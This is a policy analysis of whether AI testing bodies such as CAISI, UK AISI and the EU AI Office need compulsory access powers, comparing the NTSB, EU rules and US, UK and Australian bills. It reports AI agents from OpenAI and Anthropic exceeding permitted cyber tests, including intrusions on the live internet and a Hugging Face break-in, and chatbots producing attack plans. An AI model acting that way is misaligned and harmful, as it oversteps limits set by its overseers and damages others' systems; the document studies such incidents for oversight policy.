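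A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to describe its risk assessments to the AI Office and, in most cases, to have independent outsiders evaluate its riskiest models. The act itself requires evaluations and attempts to make the model misbehave, but leaves room for a company's own staff to do them. So a company that refuses to sign may have a weaker duty to let outsiders in, although Virkkunen has described outside testing as an obligation under the act. The European Commission was still working out who would count as a qualified outsider in June 2026, when its *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the question.

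OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to obey the act, but it must convince the Commission by other means that it complies.

The Commission encouraged companies to sign the code by warning that those that didn't could expect more requests for information and access, because the AI Office would know less about them. It can also consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

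Each of the first three articles also lets the AI Office talk with a developer before making a formal demand. In these talks, the developer can describe its tests and safeguards or offer to reduce a risk. Unlike a voluntary tester, the Commission can then make that offer legally binding, close the case, and reopen it if the developer breaks its commitment.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which is probably too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August.

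In one set of requests, the Commission asked leading developers how they secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients of either set. The second set reflects the cooperative approach, since it excluded companies that were already talking to the office about their summaries.

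The first requests made under the new powers may not have strictly required an answer, though this is unclear. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for some AI products, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer, while a request made by formal decision is stricter. However, Mondaq also warns that a model developer could be fined for ignoring a request.

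Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies that received the safety questions had answered by 9 November, and that her staff were analysing the replies (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). Arab 48 reports that the Commission wrote to Chinese companies, among others, in August. This is the best early evidence for a legal power, because CAISI and UK AISI have no known agreements with Chinese developers. But the Commission hasn't published the answers, so nobody outside it can judge their quality.

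Virkkunen also said that on 6 November the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the summer's break-ins. It asked how many there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Developers must report serious incidents, and both companies had filed reports, but the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press.

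The companies' voluntary warnings had been quicker. In late July, before the powers began, officials said both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Euronews later reported that the Commission had found these accounts insufficient. The Commission then used its powers to ask for details that the companies had left out.

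Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and neither approach has solved that problem. A developer can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and the threat of fines will help only if it leads the developer to monitor its agents better.

The next formal step could be an investigation. Virkkunen told the Portuguese news site ECO that information requests always come first (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). There was still no known evaluation under Article 92 and no known fine, so it's too early to tell whether the Commission's testers would find more than UK AISI's do.

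### How Europe got Mythos

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received frontier models in September 2026 by agreement with their developers. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI gave the agency Astra within about a week of the model's release, while Anthropic provided Mythos 5 only after months of negotiation.

The original Mythos became known in April, when UK AISI received it. By May, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen that month to demand access for ENISA. A Commission spokesperson warned that the EU would make sure it got Mythos "if needed" once its powers began in August, IAPP reported. Anthropic agreed in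 principle in June, and ENISA was testing the model by 10 September.

A British institute without legal powers of access tested Mythos about five months before a European agency whose government was about to gain them. The institute's skill and contacts evidently mattered more than the prospect of a fine. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the EU, since its powers didn't exist for most of the delay, and the American export order of 12 June blocked foreign access for part of it.

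Anthropic had already agreed in June to hand over Mythos 5, and it gave ENISA the model within six weeks of the powers taking effect. Supporters of compulsion could cite that timing, but the Commission has not said whether legal pressure made any difference. In a statement quoted by Techzine, it credited "constructive collaboration". ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, which UK AISI also lacked. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which safeguards ENISA's version of Mythos 5 had.

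If the Commission demands access to a model that the US government wants to withhold, it will face the same conflict as a British access law would. The EU has more influence than Britain because it has more customers, but the United States can retaliate. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July.

The AI Office may also lack the people to test many models, and a right to inspect model weights is of little use without engineers who know what to look for. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had over 140 staff, with more than 40 in its safety unit. Besides evaluating models, that unit has to read developers' reports, follow up incidents and prepare cases.

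### Investigators who can't make rules

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has strong access powers but almost no power to make companies act on its findings. It investigates plane crashes and major accidents on railways, roads and water. Congress created it in 1967 and later separated it from the Department of Transportation so that it could criticise the department's regulators.

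The board can enter sites, test wreckage and issue subpoenas, much as NIST can after a building failure. When its investigators find a dangerous part or practice, the board can only recommend a change, and the FAA or another regulator decides whether to require it.

Despite these powers, the board relies heavily on cooperation. It invites the airline, the manufacturer and often the pilots' union to join an investigation as "parties". Each supplies engineers or other specialists who help collect the facts, because a small agency can't employ experts on every aircraft and engine. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The parties can suggest conclusions, but the board's staff analyse the evidence, and its members decide the probable cause.

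Manufacturers benefit from being a party to an investigation because they learn quickly what went wrong with their product and can correct technical mistakes in the board's findings before they are published. Federal law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which makes candour less risky. A manufacturer may try to steer investigators away from its own errors, but the board can respond by removing it as a party or using its subpoena power.

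The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of Boeing in 2024 shows how cooperation and compulsion work together. In January a panel covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Workers had removed the panel at Boeing's factory and put it back without the bolts that hold it in place. In March the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told the Senate that Boeing had still not supplied the names of the 25 people on the team responsible for the doors. Boeing provided them the same day.

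In June Boeing discussed the investigation with journalists, which the rules for parties forbid. The NTSB stopped sharing investigative information with the company and subpoenaed it to appear at a hearing. The NTSB could punish Boeing and keep investigating, whereas CAISI would lose access to a developer's model if it punished the developer by cutting off contact.

But the board couldn't obtain records that had never been made or had been erased. Boeing said it had no record of who removed the panel, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage. The cockpit voice recorder had also recorded over the sound of the accident, because American rules required it to keep only two hours of audio. An access power is therefore most useful when another rule makes companies keep good records. AI testers would have the same difficulty if a developer did not keep records of what its agents did.

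The NTSB can't issue orders, but it says that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations over its history. That is impressive, though the board itself judges whether a response is acceptable, and many of the recipients are government agencies rather than manufacturers. Adoption can also take decades. In 1970, the board first called for technology that automatically stops trains before they collide. Congress required it in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020.

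The board had no way to make Tesla adopt a recommendation it issued in 2017. After a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, it had asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using such systems on roads they weren't designed for. Five replied, but Tesla still had not by early 2020, when the board finished investigating another fatal Autopilot crash. The board had removed Tesla as a party to that second investigation for publishing information about the crash, but it still obtained the evidence it needed.

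Compulsion has clearly helped the NTSB get evidence that a company was slow to provide. It's harder to say whether compulsion alone gives better information than consent, because the board almost always uses both. Pilots send NASA confidential reports about mistakes that never led to an accident, which the NTSB would rarely have reason to investigate. Voluntary reports like these are better than subpoenas for discovering unknown problems, though subpoenas are better for finding out what happened once a problem is known.

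The NTSB's public reports probably produce much of the compliance that legal orders produce elsewhere. The board explains in detail what failed and who should fix it, and it tracks the responses. The Secretary of Transportation must answer a recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting one. CAISI's findings come with none of this pressure, even when it has good access to a model.

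### The American reporting duty

The United States briefly required frontier developers to report on their models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The order covered general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and models trained mainly on biological data with more than 10^23.

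Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans to train such models, who held the model weights, and how they protected the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests. The order didn't make them hand over a model or run any particular test, so a company that tested little would have had few results to report. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too.

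In January 2024 the White House said the department was already using the Defense Production Act to collect this information. In September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which it expected to cover no more than 15 companies. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

The government does not seem to have published what the companies reported, so outsiders cannot compare it with what the U.S. AI Safety Institute learned with companies' consent. But the testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed while the reporting duty was in force gave testers access to the models, which the duty did not.

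The agreements also outlasted the duty, mainly because the duty rested on an executive order. A president can't repeal an act of Congress alone, so a duty set by statute would be harder to remove, though Congress could still repeal it.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, send officials to inspect a company's offices and records, and order the company to correct the problem or stop.

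These powers belong to the ministry. The act supports South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which researches AI risks and how to evaluate them, but doesn't appear to let it demand a model. The ministry could presumably ask the institute to analyse what its inspectors collect. This would separate testing from enforcement, as British MPs have proposed, but inspecting a company's records is very different from running tests on its model's weights.

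The law's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A frontier developer that preferred to keep a model private would therefore have little financial reason to grant access. It is too early to tell whether the law has produced better information than voluntary testing.

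## Does a body like NIST need statutory authority, and of what kind?

In 2026, American and British legislators made proposals ranging from a permanent budget for CAISI to a regulator that could keep a model off the market. By early December, neither Congress nor Parliament appears to have passed any of them. Under the mildest, developers could still refuse a test as freely as they can now. Most of the stronger proposals would give the new powers to somebody other than CAISI or UK AISI.

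### A permanent CAISI

Representative Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law but keep its tests voluntary. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill authorises up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" for everything CAISI would have to do. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer reports that a House rule also kept the committee from going above $20 million. Obernolte proposed and withdrew another amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

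Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, slightly better and on a slightly larger scale. The bill leaves it to a study to consider whether CAISI needs more authority and whether it should move out of NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon. The Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth could conflict with the work of a tester, which may have to recommend delaying a profitable product.

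The bill had still not reached the House floor in mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills for a vote in December. If a bill hasn't passed both chambers when the new Congress meets in January, it lapses and its sponsors have to start again.

### Private auditors with a government licence

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a more ambitious plan in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they published on 4 June. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing the private firms that audit AI developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would need an audit twice a year. They would also have to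 report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The draft would also have barred states for three years from passing new laws on how companies build AI models. Labour unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission rejected it within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft was then split into smaller bills.

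The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July. Restrepo (2026) says in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI security would license the auditors, so it's unclear how much of the work CAISI would do. The strictest rules would require companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed auditor for continuing assessments. A somewhat smaller developer would need only an annual audit of whether it follows its own published safety plan.

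A company with a weak plan could pass the second kind of audit by following that plan faithfully. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, points out that in the first kind, the auditor judges whether the plan is good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the company's own staff use the model. Such an audit would cover the internal models that an agreement to test "before release" may miss.

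Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes licensed auditing, argues that competing auditors would keep improving their methods, whereas a law that prescribed a test would soon be out of date. The government could revoke the licence of an auditor whose work proved unreliable, but it might not discover that an auditor was too lenient until something had gone wrong. The June draft also didn't require developers to follow their auditors' recommendations.

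The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Fathom wants the government to have milder powers as well, so it can make a company fix a weakness long before a catastrophe is imminent.

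LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee the day it was introduced. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On 18 November, Crowell & Moring, a law firm, still listed the bill among the priorities for the new Congress.

Illinois has taken the auditing approach at state level with SB 315. A state audit requirement can affect a developer's behaviour in other states too, since the company usually sells the same model across the country. But a state's auditors wouldn't normally have the classified knowledge about weapons that federal testers have. Trahan's office said the June draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of Illinois, California and New York, so a federal law might replace the Illinois audits before they produce much evidence.

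### Tests that a developer could not refuse

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make testing compulsory for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, through a new programme in the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers would have to supply material such as model weights and training data on request, and could not release a model without complying. The minimum fine would be $1 million for each day of a violation.

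As introduced, the bill would have the department test models, report on them and advise Congress about permanent rules, but it doesn't set a score that a model must reach. A developer could therefore comply by handing over a dangerous model, and Congress or another agency would have to decide what to do about it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

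A newer House bill, the American AI Security Act, would make a model's release depend on the results of a government review. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before releasing it or after modifying it substantially. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

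Senate negotiators were working on a third version in September. Their draft would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, a legal obligation known as a duty of care, and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state AI laws. The senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

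The Hawley-Blumenthal and Gottheimer bills would both give compulsory testing to an agency other than CAISI. CAISI could continue its voluntary work, but a developer that already had to spend a month with the NSA might see little point in a second, optional test. Congress could therefore strengthen American testing and leave CAISI with less access to models than it has now.

### A regulator advised by the testers

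In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended separating testing from enforcement. Its November report identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model and of any power to stop one. The MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to SCL, the bill would create a regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could delay or prohibit a model's release, suspend a service already in use, and pause risky training and testing.

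Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access and support their safety claims with evidence. A significant change to a system's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment, which would make it harder to avoid testing by calling a large change a minor update. The rules would apply during development as well as after release.

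Ministers would decide how much risk the public should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind in October, immediately after hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its announcement at the time. The developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But each company uses its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether a model meets it, so two companies could make the same promise and release models with very different levels of risk.

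Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, prefers a single body. In September its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an independent AI regulator with power to impose sanctions. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee complained that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent the release of dangerous ones. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), lawyers at the firm Brabners, write in *AI & Human Rights* that the proposed body would be able to do both, but they doubt that one organisation could understand how every industry uses AI.

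Combining testing and regulation in a single body would also make frontier developers warier of the testers. But if the two are separate, the MPs' regulator would have to base its decisions on UK AISI's tests, and it might be unable to justify stopping a model if the institute lost staff or access. The regulator would probably need its own right to demand information, even if UK AISI did nearly all the testing.

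The government does not appear to have answered either report by early December. Its reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November, and by convention it has two months to answer the other. Ministers have usually defended the present arrangement by praising the institute's results. In a Commons debate in May, a minister called the institute one of the only laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released their models, according to Westminster Brief. A backbench Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, mentioned in Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, is also before Parliament, but such bills rarely pass without government support.

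Australia has moved faster. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), its government announced on 10 November that frontier AI companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluations and report incidents, and that a new safety regulator would enforce both requirements. These rules, too, still need legislation.

### Senator Hassan and the new Congress

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, will take over the Senate's homeland security committee in January 2027. She requested the covert tests in which government investigators got attack plans out of four chatbots, and one of her first hearings will be about AI risks, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. In NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), she objected to companies "learning in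 public at the nation's expense" and said they should not be able to release a new model until it is clear that its safeguards would prevent this kind of misuse. She also wants companies to tell the police about people who attempt it.

Hassan's rule would reverse the current situation, in which a developer can launch a model unless somebody finds a way to stop it. But she has not said who would judge the safeguards or how good they would have to be. No system that UK AISI had tested by the end of 2025 had unbreakable safeguards, so Congress would have to choose a lower standard, such as a minimum number of hours that a skilled attacker would need to break them.

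It would also have to decide what counts as harmful help. The Government Accountability Office found that many of the details in its attack plans were already on the internet. The chatbots helped mainly by producing in hours what could otherwise have taken weeks or months, which a test that counted only secret information would miss.

Other senators would give NIST a larger role. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, published a framework in October under which NIST would write safety standards for models capable of catastrophic harm. Developers would have to give qualified testers and auditors the access they needed, and auditors would check compliance before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed that NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models. Cantwell's plan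 comes closest among the American proposals to giving a standards body's work legal force without making the body a regulator, though a framework leaves out most of the details a bill has to settle.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest, pausing advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Hassan says Democrats want to combine work from several committees into one AI package. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump can veto what they pass, and his June order ruled out mandatory licensing. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require many Republican votes.

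### The developers' own offer

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a three-part plan to slow AI development, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*. One part was to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

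An evaluator embedded at a developer could overcome some problems that an outside tester can't. They might hear about a new model months before launch, or find out that engineers are worried about a particular behaviour.

However, a company that invites an evaluator can end the invitation, limit what the evaluator sees, or forbid the evaluator from reporting to the government. An evaluator who finds something alarming may be unable to delay the launch. The offer therefore mostly improves access and does little to make a company act on the results.

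The Australian parliament's AI committee recommends making a similar arrangement compulsory, with embedded evaluators who have "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities. A law of this kind could specify who chooses and pays the evaluators and what they may report, and could bar a company from dismissing them for an unwelcome finding.

### A refusal one week before launch

A large California developer could tell its testers, days before launching a model, that they will not get the version with reduced safeguards and can buy the finished product on launch day like everyone else. Under the present agreements, it would probably face no penalty.

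| Design | Can it launch on Monday? | What a refusal could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Yes | No penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | A possible breach of the auditing duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably | State action, if the audit requires this version |
| Embedded evaluators, by invitation | Yes | An objection from the evaluator |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | A ban on release and at least $1 million a day |
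| Gottheimer-Lawler bill | No | No release before NSA access |
| Regulator proposed by British MPs | In Britain, only if the regulator allows it | Delay, prohibition or suspension |

Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the public might not hear about a refusal, since CAISI could not publish a developer's information without that developer's consent. Congress could easily improve this by requiring CAISI to report every refusal. The developer could still launch its model, but it would have to explain the refusal to customers and legislators.

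The FRONTIER Act seems to let a developer refuse CAISI access as long as it keeps its licensed auditor. If the developer refuses the auditor too, the Commerce Secretary can stop the launch only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and the best evidence of such a risk would probably have come from the test that the developer refused.

The Hawley-Blumenthal fine would matter less than the ban. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, and the minimum fine would be less than 2% of that. If the government had to spend months in court enforcing the ban, a developer might decide to launch anyway and pay the fine.

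Under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, the developer is already too late to fit a full review in before its planned launch. If it changes its mind today and gives the NSA full access, a 30-day review will end 23 days after the launch date, and an extended one 53 days after it. The bill allows a release if the government doesn't finish in time, so Congress would need to specify that the 30 days begin only once the NSA has everything it asked for. Otherwise a developer could hand over the model in pieces and release it once the deadline passes.

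The British regulator could delay the launch only in Britain, so the company would give in only if it valued that market more than keeping the model private.

A body that depends on consent would need at least the legal power to require access when a developer firmly refuses. It would not need the power to block a release, because the law could do that directly. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a developer that doesn't cooperate is prohibited from releasing its model, and the testers don't have to prove that the model is dangerous.

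### Would developers become less candid?

Critics usually object that such powers would destroy the trust that gives testers good information. This objection is more persuasive against some bills than others. Under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, anything the NSA finds could become a condition of release, so a developer has a reason to hand over the model but say as little as possible about it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill punishes a refusal severely but attaches no automatic penalty to a bad result. It might therefore give a developer less reason to hide problems once testing begins, even though it sounds harsher.

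The Australian committee's partial solution for incident reports would bar regulators from imposing penalties based on information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish a company for what they found. A similar rule for test results would resemble the protection that American pilots get when they report mistakes.

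No such rule could fully protect a developer. If testers discover that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a government is unlikely to ignore the finding just because it came from a protected test. Even without new powers, the Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models in June. A law could protect companies from fines for faults they disclose, but it would have to leave the government free to delay a dangerous model, and a delay may cost a developer more than a fine.

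### Developers in other countries

The British MPs acknowledge that most of the companies building advanced models are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Australia's committee suggests that companies training models abroad could meet Australian requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. For example, CAISI might test an American model and Australia might accept the result, which would spare developers from repeating tests in every country. But the other countries would then depend on CAISI to test thoroughly and on the White House to let it share what it learned. In 2026, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

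Openly published models are harder to regulate because a Chinese developer that posts its weights online may have no American or British office to fine. Opponents of mandatory testing can fairly object that it would delay American companies but not these competitors. A separate Gottheimer bill would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices, but private companies could still use them. The objection to mandatory testing is weaker for the most dangerous abilities if closed American models reach them first, because testing those models would still give defenders an early warning.

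### Are there enough testers?

A compulsory scheme could easily need more testers than CAISI has. As an invented example, suppose five developers each release six models or major updates a year, and a proper review takes eight people one month. The 30 reviews would occupy 20 people all year if launches were evenly spaced. Launches tend not to be, and three in one month would need 24 people at once. This is why the cap on expert staff in the AI Security and Innovation Act matters. A shortage would be especially damaging under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, because a developer can release its model if the NSA misses the deadline.

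Licensed auditors are one answer, since private firms can pay more than the government and expand faster. Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. The opinion newsletter amuse on X warns that a shortage of approved auditors could create long waiting lists, and that small developers could run out of money before their turn. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office study the market each year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence, which would reveal a shortage but not end it.

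The two kinds of tester could share the work, with private auditors checking a company's security and records and cleared officials testing for weapons risks. Congress would still have to pay enough to keep those officials. At $20 million a year, CAISI's budget would be about a quarter of UK AISI's.

### Protecting trade secrets

A company that must hand over its model weights risks more than one that chooses what to show, and a government office holding copies of several companies' weights would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

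Criminal penalties for leaks would help, but it is safer not to move the weights. Testers can usually work on the developer's servers, with a legal right to the model version and the time they need. Embedded evaluators would make this easier. Private auditors add another risk, since one firm may work for several competitors. The FRONTIER Act includes rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, but auditors will still remember one company's best ideas when they work for the next.

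### When the test itself is dangerous

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what UK AISI's cyber tests permitted, including on the live internet. These accidents gave opponents of compulsory testing a newer argument.

Such accidents are more likely with a reduced-safeguard model. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer that doubts the testers' precautions can refuse to supply such a model until the precautions improve. A law that required developers to supply it without conditions would remove that check. The European Commission's power to make a developer switch off logging could have a similar effect. It keeps the company from watching its testers, but it might also keep the company from noticing that its model had escaped.

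These incidents suggest that any power to require access should come with duties for the testers. A law could require them to run reduced-safeguard models on isolated networks unless a test really needs the internet, to record everything the model does, and to report accidents as promptly as developers must. It should also settle whether the government or the developer pays if a model damages someone else's system during a compulsory test. The incidents don't show that governments should leave testing to the companies, whose own tests led to the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

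Somebody would have to enforce those duties. British MPs have proposed a regulator that could pause high-risk testing. If Parliament extended this power to government tests, the regulator could stop a test run by UK AISI. If UK AISI were the regulator, it would have to decide whether its own test was too dangerous to continue.
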